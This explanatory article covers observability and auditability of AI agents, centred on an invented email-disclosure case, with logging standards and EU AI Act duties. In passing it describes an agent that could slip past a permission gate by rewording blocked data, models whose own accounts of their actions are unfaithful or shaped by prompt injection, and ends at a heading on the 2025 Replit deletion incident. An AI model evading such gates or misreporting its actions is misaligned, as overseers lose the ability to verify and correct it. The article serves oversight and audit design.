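# Observability of AI agents: action records, continuous testing, independent audit and outside control

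## What it means to observe an AI agent

Observability is the degree to which outsiders can work out what a system did, and what state it was in, from the evidence it leaves. Control engineers gave the word its technical meaning around 1960, and software engineers later adopted it. In the past few years, researchers, companies and governments have applied it to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in many steps with little human input. An agent is observable to the organisation that runs it when people can establish what it did without relying on the agent's own account.

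Interest in observing AI agents comes from their ability to act without a human in the loop. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that such an agent may take several consequential actions in quick succession before anyone notices. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree, with little in an image classifier and a good deal in a language model that can plan and book a holiday.

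### One email, and what could have gone wrong

A company's agent reads customer records, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed private data. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use a case like this in *Auditable Agents* to ask what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible.

The company is the operator, the organisation that runs the agent and answers for its use. At the agent's core is a language model, which the company gets from a provider. The model itself only produces output, mostly text. Everything else falls to the harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and carries out its actions. (Chan and colleagues call much of this "scaffolding".)

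A run is one agent's work on one task from start to finish. In outline, the harness first builds a prompt from the company's standing instructions, the employee's request and anything relevant in memory. The model responds with a tool call, a request for the harness to do something, in this case to look up a customer. The harness queries the database, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again. After a few such rounds, the model produces another tool call containing the address, subject line and body of an email. The harness passes the email to the mail server, which is the first time anything leaves the company.

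Some harnesses put a permission gate at this point, a check outside the model that allows, blocks or holds a tool call before it takes effect. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) gives the example of a rule that stops an agent from emailing outsiders just after it has processed data from a suspicious source, unless the user approves.

If the harness also stores what the agent saw and did, the company has an action record. Papers call this a log, a trace or a transcript. Here the record would contain the request, the database query and its results, the tool call with the full text of the email, and the mail server's reply.

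Without that record, the company has only the email and the complaint, which could have several causes. The agent may have misread an ambiguous request; Díaz and colleagues mention an instruction to "email Mike" that ends with the wrong Mike receiving sensitive information. Someone may have planted instructions in a document that the agent read, an attack known as prompt injection. Or the database tool may have returned more data than the query called for, and the model copied it into the email. A misread request calls for clearer instructions or a confirmation step, prompt injection for a security investigation, and a faulty database tool for a repair. If the company guesses the wrong cause, it will leave the fault in place.

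### Where the idea comes from

The engineers' society IEEE dates the concept to work by Rudolf Kalman in 1960. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, describes a system by its state, the least information about its past that suffices to predict how that past will affect its future. Nobody can measure the state directly. An observer sees only the inputs that go in and the outputs that come out. For a linear system the relations are

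dx/dt = Fx + Gu and y = Hx,

where x is the state, u the input and y the output. The matrix F governs how the state evolves by itself, G how inputs push it, and H which parts of it show up in the output. A system is observable when the outputs over time, together with the known inputs, pin down x. Where the matrices are constant there is a simple test: stack H, HF, HF² and so on up to HFⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of state variables, and check that the stack has rank n.

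A cart rolling along a track at constant speed illustrates the test. Its state is its position and speed. A position sensor is enough to determine both, since two successive readings give the speed. The stacked rows are (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have rank two. A sensor that reads only speed gives the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), which have rank one. However accurate it is, it cannot determine where the cart is, because two carts a kilometre apart moving at the same speed would produce identical readings.

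Kalman proved in general that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable. In systems that fail the observability test, the rest includes modes of behaviour that cannot be determined by measuring the available outputs (Gilbert, 1963). Kalman also noted that two systems can respond identically from rest although one is stable and the other unstable.

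For agents too, the questions an observer can settle depend on which outputs someone chose to capture, and more of the same output may add nothing. A company that archives every sent email has the same problem as the man with the speedometer. The rank test does not carry over to agents, because it applies to linear systems and a language model is nonlinear. Kalman wrote that nothing was known about nonlinear systems in this context. For an agent, observability is therefore a judgement about whether particular evidence can settle a particular question. The email agent's operator might be able to determine which customer record the agent opened but have no way to determine why the model put a certain line into the draft.

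Software engineers use the term more loosely. Those who run programs spread over many machines collect metrics (numbers such as requests per second), logs (time-stamped entries about events) and traces (linked records of one request's path through several services). They call a system observable if these records let them explain a fault that nobody foresaw. This practice works less well for agents. In *Agentic Service-Oriented Computing*, Beheshti, Chang and colleagues (2026) contrast a conventional service, which receives a fully specified request and returns a bounded response, with an agent, which may receive a vague goal and work out how to pursue it. On the afternoon of the email, every database query ran fast, the mail server reported success and no error appeared anywhere, so the system was healthy by the usual measures. Beheshti and colleagues therefore want records that span the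 whole chain from reasoning to action.

### Neighbouring terms, tried on the email

Monitoring means watching runs, live or soon after, and raising alerts. It can be done by fixed rules or by a monitor model, an AI model that reads other models' action records and flags problems. A good monitor might have spotted an account number in the draft and stopped the draft. But monitoring can leave no record. Chan and colleagues compare it to the filter in a messaging app, which can delete a harmful message at once without anyone keeping the chat. They found cloud providers offering some customers live checks for abuse with no stored logs. A company on such terms might have received an alert, but it would have no logs to consult if a complaint arrived the next morning.

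Transparency is a looser term for openness about a system in general, such as which model it uses, how the provider tested it and where the operator deploys it. Chan and colleagues consider it close to their own term, visibility, which they prefer because regulators use it more. With transparency, the company would have the provider's documentation, and the recipient might get a notice that an agent wrote the email, but this would not identify the record the private data came from.

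Interpretability concerns whether anyone can understand what inside the model led it to generate a particular output. Chan and colleagues keep the related term explainability separate from visibility for this reason. The company can have either kind of knowledge without the other. It can establish that its agent sent one customer's data to another without knowing what in the model produced the message. And a complete account of the model's internal computation would not show whether an employee had approved the message.

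Auditability means leaving enough trustworthy evidence for someone to judge compliance and responsibility later. The company could then show a client or a regulator which rule applied to the customer data, whether the agent's actions broke it and who signed off. People with no reason to take the company's word must be able to trust the evidence, so writers on the subject ask for tamper-evident records, which let a checker detect later changes.

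Accountability means that someone must answer for an action to a body that can judge it and require a remedy. Nian and colleagues define it more narrowly, as an auditor's ability to determine whether the system complied and to assign responsibility for violations. Under their definition, the email case is closed once an auditor reaches a sound verdict, but under the wider one it stays open until someone with the power to do so makes the company notify the customer, pay, or change its practice. The wider definition serves the public better, because a company could keep flawless records that no outsider has any right to demand.

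### Nadella's seven principles and their predecessors

On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay on how organisations should deploy advanced models. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, proposes treating a model the way a security department treats a powerful employee. The employee need not be malicious; anyone capable, with access to important systems, can make mistakes or fall under someone else's influence. He sets out seven "principles of observability":

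1. Model diversity: no important outcome should depend on one model alone, and no model should verify its own work.
2. Observe everything: every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that people can read, so that they can reproduce how an outcome came about without the model's testimony.
3. Verifiability: organisations should test the entire system continuously, including failures, attacks, edge cases and system changes.
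4. Independent controls: organisations should be able to determine for themselves what a model can access and do.
5. Independent auditability: validation should be independent of the model under examination, and no single model should control both a system's behaviour and the evidence about it.
6. Containment: organisations should assume from the start that a model is compromised, and an authorised person should always be able to pause it or shut it down mid-task.
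7. Incident disclosure: after a failure, those affected should hear promptly, and the industry should learn which controls failed and how to prevent a repeat.

Only "observe everything" matches the engineers' sense of observability. Verifiability is about testing; independent controls and containment are about power over the agent; and incident disclosure is about duties to other people. One reason to use the word so broadly is that an operator who can see an agent misbehave but cannot stop it has gained little. Microsoft also has a commercial interest, since it sells Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, and would benefit from a market in which customers buy their controls separately from their models. That does not count against the principles, but they are a vendor's proposal, and Nadella offers no measurements to support them.

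Many of these ideas are older. Chan and colleagues wrote in early 2024 for regulators and the public, and they define visibility as information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used. They assess three ways of getting it: identifiers that mark an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. In the email example, an identifier would tell the recipient that an agent had written the message and could link it to the company behind the agent. Both that company and the firms whose tools the agent uses could keep logs, since each firm sees the requests that reach its tool. A mail provider's log might confirm what the agent sent even if the company's own log were missing. Chan and colleagues do not recommend adopting these measures immediately. If agents stand in for people in much of life, they argue, information about agents amounts to information about their users, and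 governments or companies could abuse it. Nadella's essay does not raise this concern. *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a legal analysis that discusses their work, calls visibility a priority for developers and regulators and judges that it remains limited.

In Google's 2025 statement for people who build agents, Díaz and colleagues say that an agent's actions, and where feasible its planning, must be observable and auditable, because nobody can confirm that an opaque agent is acting faithfully or diagnose its faults. They want logs to record the inputs, the tools invoked, the parameters passed, the outputs and, ideally, the intermediate reasoning. They also require developers to label each available action by its properties, such as whether it only reads data or changes something, and whether it touches sensitive material. If the customer lookup had carried such a label, a reviewer or an automatic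 rule could have detected at once that an outgoing email followed a sensitive read.

An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 produced a consensus text with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Its companion report on agents lists ten principles. One is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during execution and afterwards. Separate principles cover legibility, which is the ability to understand those actions, and the power to interrupt an agent. The report also recommends continuous monitoring that runs independently of the agent instead of relying on the agent's own reports. Specialists therefore already agreed on the need for evidence that does not depend on the model's own account when Nadella demanded it, and his distinctive step is to make it a condition of trust.

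### From responsibility to observability

Under his second principle, Nadella writes, "If it can't be observed, it can't be trusted!" His essay contains an argument for this, though he does not set it out in order. The operator is responsible for what the agent does, and can meet that responsibility with evidence from outside the model but not with the agent's word or the provider's assurance. An operator without such evidence therefore has no adequate basis for trusting the agent with anything that matters.

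Nadella writes that organisations cannot outsource responsibility for what intelligence does on their behalf, but he asserts this opening premise more than he defends it. One can object that the operator is often the party least able to prevent the harm. It did not train the model, cannot inspect it in any useful way, and may have bought the harness and the tools as well. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in real deployments as a chain that may run from user to agent to third-party add-on to tool to outside service. The objection is a good argument against holding the operator solely responsible, but a weaker one against requiring it to answer first. The operator chose to connect an agent to its customer database and to a mail server, the recipient deals only with the operator, and the operator can pursue its suppliers afterwards. To do that it needs evidence of where the fault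 lay, so observability is more useful to the operator when blame is shared.

A model that has followed a planted instruction may give an account of its actions shaped by the same instruction. Many models also write out reasoning before they act. Nadella wants that reasoning open to view but concedes that nobody yet knows how to make it consistently faithful. The agent's account is still useful as a lead to check against other evidence, which is how investigators often use the statements of unreliable witnesses.

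The provider's assurance is harder to dismiss, but it cannot establish what happened in this company's harness, with this database, on the day of the email. Companies rely on their suppliers' assurances for databases, lifts and medicines, and few of them repeat the supplier's tests. A provider that has tested a model at length may know far more about its weaknesses than any customer could find out. If it honestly reports that the model seldom leaks data in tests, the operator has grounds for expecting few incidents. But Chan and colleagues observe that testing before release does not account for what users and deployers do later, when they retrain a model, connect it to tools or structure its work differently. They also observe that two agents built on the same underlying system can have different tools and behave differently.

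An operator can hold a complete record of an agent's actions and still fail in its responsibility, because nobody read the record, because it ran to thousands of pages, or because the agent had already sent the email and a record of a disclosure does not undo it. Outside evidence helps an operator meet the duties that arise after harm, which are to find out what happened, tell the people affected and correct the cause. Preventing harm also requires permissions and a stop switch held outside the model, which is presumably why Nadella puts them on the same list as outside evidence.

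One objection to this conclusion is that people trust a great deal that they cannot inspect. A patient under anaesthetic does not observe the surgeon, passengers do not watch the pilot, and an employer cannot see what an employee is thinking. Arguably, someone who verifies everything is not trusting at all.

Chan and colleagues describe the arrangements that surround delegation between humans. Employers supervise staff and review their performance. Shareholders have audits, company reports, directors' legal duties and sometimes the power of dismissal. Citizens have public records and freedom-of-information requests. In each case, trust in a person whose mind nobody can inspect rests partly on other people's ability to examine that person's conduct. Surgeons likewise work in front of colleagues and leave notes, and aircraft carry flight recorders. A dismissed employee loses a livelihood and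 a negligent surgeon can lose a licence, but an agent has no comparable stake, so trust in it depends more on records.

This reply defends the slogan but also narrows it. It requires that people can examine an agent's conduct, which is much less than understanding its internals, and only where a failure would matter. An agent that sorts a private photo collection can go unobserved without much harm. The reply also clarifies what is being trusted. Nadella ends by writing that the most trustworthy system will be the one "that enables us to trust the model the least". On that view, observability lets an operator depend on a whole system while placing little trust in the model inside it. Some of the trust shifts to the harness, the record and whoever maintains them, and those can fail too.

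### Whether observability is enough

Products for tracing agents already display prompts, tool calls, timings and errors, and engineers use them every day to find faults. The case for auditability therefore depends on what it would add to these tools.

Nian and colleagues answer that such a tool can work as designed and still leave the important questions open. Suppose the company's dashboard shows that the agent queried the customer database and then called the email tool. Company policy permits staff to send customer data outside only with a manager's approval. If the tool does not record approvals, the dashboard is consistent with both a compliant run and a violation, so the correct verdict is that compliance cannot be determined. Logging more prompts will not change that. The same problem arises if the trace omits which category of data the agent handled or on whose authority it acted,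 or if an administrator could have edited the entries. Nian and colleagues list five conditions that a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. In their survey of earlier work, they found that observability tooling left two of them unaddressed, the attribution of responsibility and the integrity of the evidence. They based that finding on what published papers specify and did not test commercial products, some of which may do better.

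The disagreement is partly about definitions. If observability includes everything Nadella means by "observe everything", including tamper-proof evidence, then it already covers much of what Nian and colleagues call auditability. In practice, the two differ in who has to be convinced. An engineer debugging an agent trusts the company's logs and wants to know what to repair, while a customer whose data ended up in the wrong place doesn't trust them and wants to know whether the company broke its own rules. A trace good enough for the engineer may be useless to the customer, and the company usually has to decide what to record before it knows which of them will ask.

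## What a record of an agent's actions must contain

One way to decide is to start from the verdict and work back. Nian and colleagues divide the verdict into five slots for an auditor to fill, and from each slot they derive a condition that the record must meet. A record can meet any four of the conditions and fail the fifth, as these invented versions of the email record do.

| Condition | The auditor's question | A record that fails on this condition alone |
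|---|---|---|
| Recoverable actions | What happened? | It lists every step and approval, but the entry for the email omits the text, so nobody can see what the agent disclosed. |
| Coverage of the whole run | In what circumstances? | It has the database search, the approval and the sent email in full, but leaves out an earlier attempt that the permission gate blocked. |
| Checkable rules | Did the agent comply? | It has every step in full, but company rules allow emails only to customers who have consented, and it has no field for consent. |
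| Traceable responsibility | Who or what was responsible? | It identifies the agent that sent the email but not the employee who asked for it. |
| Intact evidence | Can anyone trust the record? | It has everything above, in a database table that an administrator can edit without leaving a trace. |

The conditions still depend on one another. Nobody can check a rule against an action that the harness never recorded, and if someone can silently edit a record, everything in it is in doubt. It is less certain that five is the right number. Nian and colleagues argue that other candidates either reduce to these five or belong elsewhere. They count timeliness as part of checking rules, and privacy as a limit on how a company may collect evidence. But they chose the form of the verdict themselves, and they concede having no formal proof that the list is complete. A court deciding on compensation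 would also want to know how much harm the email did. That depends on what the recipient did with the data, which none of the five slots records.

### Counting actions and counting fields

Missing events and missing details are different faults, so Nian and colleagues measure them separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the record at all:

coverage = relevant actions with an entry ÷ all relevant actions.

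Fidelity is the average, over only the actions that appear in the record, of the share of each action's necessary fields that the record kept. An action's necessary fields are those needed to reconstruct its outward effect.

In a hypothetical run, an agent takes ten relevant actions and the harness records eight, so coverage is 8/10, or 0.8. An auditor needs five fields to reconstruct each action: the tool, the time, the target (such as an email address), the content and the reply. Every entry has the tool, time and target but lacks the content and reply, so fidelity is 3/5, or 0.6. The record therefore has 24 of the 50 fields needed to reconstruct the whole run, a little under half, which can't be worked out from coverage or fidelity alone.

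A log that records only "email tool called" for each email scores 1 on coverage and close to 0 on fidelity. Because fidelity ignores unrecorded actions, a company could raise its fidelity score by deleting its lowest-scoring entries, though its coverage would fall. Neither measure weighs actions by importance. In the invented run, coverage is 0.8 whether the two missing actions were spelling checks, which the auditor doesn't need, or included the email, without which the record is no use for the complaint.

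Nian and colleagues divide a run into phases, which are stretches of consecutive steps of the same kind, such as searching, drafting or approval. They measure coverage of the run as the share of phases that an auditor could identify from the record. They also measure how much is missing, in steps or in time, because a record that covers nine-tenths of the phases may lack one step or a thousand.

A run counts as auditable when every measure reaches a threshold chosen for that deployment. The paper leaves open where to set the thresholds and does not report a complete audit of a deployed system. So far, the measures offer a precise way to describe the gaps in a record.

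### Why one missing field matters so much

Because the dashboard omitted approvals, it could not show whether the company had followed its policy. To apply a rule such as "no email without prior approval", an auditor must know that the agent sent an email, when it did so, and whether someone with the authority had approved that email by then. If the record has no field for approvals, a run that a manager approved looks the same as one that nobody approved, just as Kalman's two carts look the same to a speed sensor.

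Nian and colleagues prove a general version. A rule applied to a record can have three results: compliance, violation or undecidable. If a field that the rule requires appears in none of the relevant entries, the result is undecidable. Harnesses usually write their entries to a fixed template, so the same field is missing in every run, which affects every rule that depends on it. If a company's records omit approvals and 3 of its 20 rules depend on them, the records can settle at most 17 of the rules, however complete they are otherwise.

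Logging more events with the same template does not help, because it only adds more values for existing fields. The company could store every query and draft, and the records of the two runs would still match. The model might write in its reasoning that the manager had approved, but that is only the agent's own account. A new field would help, as would a second source that happens to contain the missing information, such as the log of a separate approval system. Later analysis cannot recover information that nobody captured and that left no trace elsewhere.

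The paper describes this as "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from the definitions. Taken literally, it is also slightly too strong. Approval is a required field for a rule such as "no email outside the company without approval", but an auditor who sees that the agent wrote only to a colleague can establish compliance without it. The result holds for the runs in which approval makes a difference, which are the ones people complain about.

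A record needs to distinguish an empty field from a missing one. If the harness writes an "approved by" line for every email and leaves it blank when nobody approved, a blank is evidence of a violation. If the harness fills in the line only some of the time, a blank could equally mean that the recording failed. Nian and colleagues' measure cannot by itself tell a phase that never happened from one that wasn't recorded, so they suggest explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

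*From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, proposes that the harness write an entry before each action, another after it, and another if it fails. A "before" entry with no later entry then suggests that the action was interrupted. Yu also recommends that entries include the parameters of each tool call and a link to the request that triggered it. However, the paper's sample code omits both from the entry before an action, which stores only the time, session, function name and phase.

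All of this applies to rules that a machine could check. The recipient's complaint involves a different kind of rule, because whether an email discloses private information depends on what its words would reveal to a reader. Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. For now, a person has to judge whether an email breaks one, and needs its full text to do so.

### The email run, written out

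The following record would let an auditor answer most of the questions about the email. In this invented case, company rules forbid account numbers in outgoing mail and require a manager to approve any email with customer data that is going outside the company.

| Time | Who or what | Action | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:05 | J. Marsh, sales | Asked the agent to email Dana Reed about a late order | Run began |
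| 14:02:09 | Agent | Searched the customer database for "Reed" | Database returned two customers, Dana Reed and Daniel Reed |
| 14:02:31 | Agent | Tried to send draft 1 to Dana Reed | Permission gate blocked it because it contained an account number |
| 14:02:48 | Agent | Wrote draft 2 without the account number | Harness saved both drafts |
| 14:02:50 | Agent | Tried to send draft 2 | Gate held it for a manager |
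| 14:06:12 | P. Lin, manager | Approved draft 2 | Gate released it |
| 14:06:13 | Harness | Passed draft 2 to the mail server | Server accepted it |

Draft 2 still contained Daniel Reed's home address, and Dana Reed complained the next day. An auditor can work out from this record and the saved drafts that the search was too broad, that the agent mixed up two customers, and that the gate stopped one disclosure while the manager let another through.

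If the record omits everything between the search and the final email, the auditor sees customer data leaving the company with no sign of approval, and may well conclude that the agent got past the gate. The company then repairs a gate that worked, and nobody talks to the manager who missed the address. If the record keeps the approval but not the blocked attempt, the approved email looks like the agent's first attempt. This hides the near miss with the account number, and an agent that attempts the same thing every day would seem harmless. If the record keeps the block but not the retry, the auditor may believe the gate stopped the email and look for the leak somewhere else.

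Nian and colleagues use nearly the same sequence to show that an auditor who sees only the search and the final email cannot tell a clean run from a retry that circumvented the policy. Even with the full sequence, the auditor can tell them apart only if the record includes the drafts. The second attempt here was a correction, but it would have been an evasion if the agent had written out the account number in words to get it past the filter. The approval entry must also identify the draft that the manager read, because "approved: yes" could also mean that the manager approved draft 1 or merely agreed that someone should write to Dana Reed.

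### Which actions are meaningful enough to record

Nadella wants evidence of every "meaningful" action but does not define the word. Nian and colleagues refer to policy-relevant actions, in which they include tool calls, requests to outside services, file operations, database queries, approvals and handovers to other agents, but not every internal state of the model.

The record should include steps that only read data, as well as actions that change something in the world, such as sending, paying or deleting. In the email run, the trouble began with a database search, which a record of changes alone would omit. Some rules also depend on what an agent has read. One example in the paper forbids any external network call after the agent has opened a certain class of data, unless the data has been cleaned first. Prompt injection, too, usually arrives through something the agent reads.

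It is harder to decide how much of each to keep. A coding agent may open thousands of files in an afternoon, few of which will ever matter. Recording adds little delay. Aegis, a permission gate that some of the same researchers built, checked and recorded tool calls with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Storage and privacy are bigger concerns. A log that copies every customer file an agent opens becomes a second customer database, quite possibly with looser access controls than the first.

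A sensible compromise is to log every read, including what the agent opened and which version, but to store the content only if the company could not fetch it again. A web page may change, so the log needs a copy. A reference is enough for an internal document whose old versions the company keeps.

Whoever decides which actions are relevant also sets the denominator of the coverage score. A company that classes database searches as irrelevant could report complete coverage of the email run even if its record lacks the entry that explains the run. Nian and colleagues define the relevant actions independently of any particular set of rules, so that a company can't trim the list to fit the rules it has. The company could still choose a list that suits it in other ways, so an outside auditor should read the list of exclusions before the score.

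Records of delegated work can mislead an auditor. In one of the paper's examples, Agent A hands a task to Agent B, which picks a third-party add-on, which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log shows Agent B's call, but not that Agent A started the task or that Agent B chose the add-on during the task. An auditor with that log would probably blame Agent B. A handover is therefore a meaningful action, even though it changes nothing outside the system. The record should show who delegated the task, in what words, with what permissions, and what came back. Agent B also needs its own record, because an entry in Agent A's log that reads "subtask complete" leaves out everything Agent B did.

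Nian and colleagues score this by tracing the chain of responsibility from whatever carried out the action back to the person who started it. An action counts towards completeness only if the record preserves the entire chain. A record with only the nearest of four links adds nothing to the completeness score, though it still counts towards the average length of the recovered chains. According to the paper, Aegis supports the other four conditions but meets this one only in part, because its records identify the immediate executor and the session but not the full chain of delegation behind them.

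When several agents contribute to one draft, the outcome depends on a web of influences rather than a single chain. An ordinary trace lists what each step did but not which earlier results it relied on, so an auditor has to infer the connections. If the agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the evidence. The paper also leaves open how to combine these parts into one verdict without giving any single party the complete record.

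### Standards and law at the end of 2026

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that publishes common formats for metrics, logs and traces. Its conventions for generative AI give agents' actions standard names, so software from different suppliers can read the same record. A run appears as a tree of "spans", each a timed entry for one operation, with the agent at the top and its model calls and tool calls underneath. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*, published in May 2026, lists three coding assistants that already export records through OpenTelemetry: VS Code Copilot, OpenAI Codex and Claude Code. In October, Anthropic began a public beta of trace export for developers who build agents on its platform (Smith, 2026, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*).

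The April 2026 text of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires a tool call's record to include only the name of the operation and, if the call fails, the type of error. It recommends including the tool's name and an identifier for the call, and makes the arguments and result opt-in. With the default settings, the entry for the email run would show that the email tool ran, when and for how long, but not the address, text or reply. The entry would have two of the five fields in the earlier example, the tool and the time, so its fidelity would be 0.4.

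OpenTelemetry uses this default because prompts and outputs are bulky and often sensitive, privacy rules may restrict their storage, and the engineers who monitor a system's performance may have no legitimate reason to read customers' messages. For production systems where these concerns apply, it recommends storing the content elsewhere, under separate access controls, with a reference in the trace. A company that captures the arguments and the result could raise fidelity for the email to 1.

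OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes fields for the agent's name and version, the model and the amount of text processed, but none for the person who delegated the task or approved an action. A record with only these fields therefore cannot be used to check whether the agent followed an approval rule. TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, argues that the conventions are written for developers looking for bugs, and that an auditor would need a record linking each approval to the specific action it authorised.

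Kube Agentic Networking, a project within Kubernetes (the widely used system for running software across many machines), offers a partial remedy. It proposes a field recording whether a policy check allowed or denied an action, and an identifier, passed along with each request, for the user who delegated authority. These would capture the gate's decisions and the start of the chain, but not the manager's approval of draft 2. A company can add its own approval field today, but other suppliers' tools will not be able to interpret it.

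The conventions are also unfinished. The project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they were still marked "Development" on 21 August, with no official release. Companies that build on them now may have to rename fields later.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have developed a broader standard, which covers event logging in AI systems of all kinds. It sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, for use alongside a risk management system, according to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*. The standard had reached its final draft by June 2026, according to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026). The German standards body DIN now lists it as ISO/IEC 24970:2026 in the project entry *Artificial intelligence*, which shows the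 European version as still a final draft.

A companion European standard, EN 18229-1, is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. In June it was still a draft open for comment. According to VDE, the German association of electrical engineers, the draft covers how to implement logging and how to use risk management to identify the events worth logging. That leaves it largely to each company to decide which actions are meaningful, subject to the findings of its risk assessment.

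Unlike voluntary standards such as these, the AI Act is binding, but its logging duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, follow the system after it goes on the market, and monitor its operation. The article lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result, which is close to an approval field. Article 12 does not itself require tamper-evident records.

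Articles 19 and 26 of the Act require providers and deployers to keep automatically generated logs for a period suited to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The provider is whoever places the finished system on the market, which need not be the company that supplied the model, and the deployer is roughly what this account calls the operator. The duty covers only logs under their control. If an outside agent did part of the work and its owner holds the log, a deployer that complies with Article 26 may still have a gap in the middle of its record of the run.

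None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. They will now apply to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and to high-risk systems embedded in products from 2 August 2028, according to the leasing industry's federation, Leaseurope.

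Annex III includes recruitment and credit scoring, so an agent that screens job applicants would normally come under the logging rules. An agent that writes to customers about late orders probably would not, and its operator would then have no duty under these articles to keep an action record. Data protection law would still apply to the disclosure of Daniel Reed's address.

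## What makes a record readable to people

A record that runs to forty pages of machine output is of little use to Dana Reed, even if it has every necessary field. Nadella asks for evidence that people can read, which could mean three things. The raw record is what the harness stored during the run. A summary is a shorter account that a person or program makes afterwards. The agent's explanation is its answer when someone asks what it did, and is usually the easiest of the three to read and the least reliable.

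### The record, the summary and the explanation

After the complaint, the company could consult all three. Its raw record has the seven entries listed earlier, plus both drafts. A summary might read, "The agent looked up the customer, drafted an email about a late order and sent it once a manager had approved it." If asked, the agent might reply that it found Dana Reed's details and wrote to her about her order.

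The raw record lacks context. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) discusses agents that work through a web browser. The record of such an agent may show a click on a "submit" button but not that the click started a formal procedure or changed who could see a file. An engineer at the company might know what the click did, but a customer or a judge would not.

Everything in the summary above is true, but it leaves out the step where the trouble began, when the search returned two customers. Shi and DiFranzo call this risk compression. The user gets a concise result from a run of many steps, and that result leaves out the decisive step.

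A model's explanation of its actions may omit any part of what happened, and it may include things that never happened. The model generates it like any other text, from whatever is in the prompt at the time, and after a long run the prompt may no longer contain the early steps. Shi and DiFranzo describe a risk of substitution, in which the system that acted also supplies the explanation, the check and the statement of confidence that justify the act.

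For this reason even a clear explanation can't count as independent evidence. The harness writes the raw record regardless of what the model might say later, so that record can be used as independent evidence. Any of the model's own text in it, such as the drafts, proves only that the model wrote that text.

A summary is independent only if something other than the agent wrote it from the record. A second model that reads only the agent's closing message will repeat the agent's mistakes. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a human reviewer who sees only that message has the same problem. They examined 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, and found that only four clearly described a checker separate from the component that acted. One person did most of the classifying. The systems may also have checks that the documents don't mention, so the count measures only what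 outsiders can find out.

### Too many runs to read

Reading every raw record would avoid the problem of bad summaries, but it takes too much time when a company runs many agents. Suppose a company's agents complete 10 million runs in a year and a person needs ten minutes to read each record. Reading them all would take 100 million minutes, or about 1.7 million hours, which is more than 800 person-years at 2,000 working hours a year. Ten minutes is plenty to read the seven entries of the email run but far too little for the record of a coding agent that worked all afternoon.

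Reading a random one per cent would still occupy eight people full-time. It would give a good estimate of how often common faults occur, but not rare ones. If one run in 100,000 discloses private data, there are 100 such runs in the year. The sample will contain one of them on average, and there is a better than one in three chance that it will contain none.

Operators use software, including monitor models, to pick out the runs that people should read, and they can miss whatever the software misses. People read the raw record when they already have a reason to look at a particular run. In practice, a record is readable if a person can trace a complaint or an alert to the right entries, and any sentence of a summary to the entries it is based on.

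### Five readers of one email

Those who have a reason to look do not all need the same thing. Shi and DiFranzo distinguish five audiences and argue that one record rarely serves them all without translation. For the email to Dana Reed, their needs might look like this:

| Reader | What the reader needs | What the view would contain |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Enough detail to find the fault | The prompts, the search results, both drafts and the gate's responses |
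| Operator | Current risks and who is dealing with them | An alert that an email contained another customer's data, and the name of the person handling it |
| Auditor | Grounds for a verdict on compliance | The rules in force at 14:06, the agent's permissions and P. Lin's approval of draft 2 |
| User | What the agent did for them and what they can still change | For J. Marsh, the final text, the recipient and a note that nobody can recall the email |
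| Affected third party | What happened to them, who is responsible and how to get it corrected | For Daniel Reed, a notice that the company sent his home address to another customer, and a contact |

Daniel Reed has the most to lose but is the least likely to find out, because he never used the agent and never received the email. Shi and DiFranzo note that the person who gives an agent permission may not be the one who needs a remedy, and that someone in Reed's position can't find the complaint procedure without a notice and a reference to the action.

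Separate views protect customers' privacy. Giving everyone the developer's view would be simpler, but it would send Daniel Reed's address to still more people and tell him about Dana Reed's late order. Separate views can become inconsistent, though, so that the auditor reads about one approved email while the customer service department apologises for a "system error".

A shared action identifier links the records of a single action. As soon as the model produces a tool call, the harness gives it a unique number. The gate's decision, the manager's approval and the mail server's reply all carry this number, and the company prints it at the foot of the email. When Dana Reed complains, she quotes the number, and a clerk can use it to find the run among 10 million. The notice to Daniel Reed has the same number, so if he doubts the company's version, an auditor can compare that version with the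 original entries.

The identifier becomes more useful as more systems store it. OpenTelemetry's conventions already recommend one for each tool call. But when an agent's work moves into another organisation's software, the trail ends unless that organisation also stores the identifier. Having an identifier also doesn't give a person the right to an answer. Of Shi and DiFranzo's 63 documents, 37 clearly described traces or monitoring, but only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and have it reviewed.

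### The Replit deletion of July 2025

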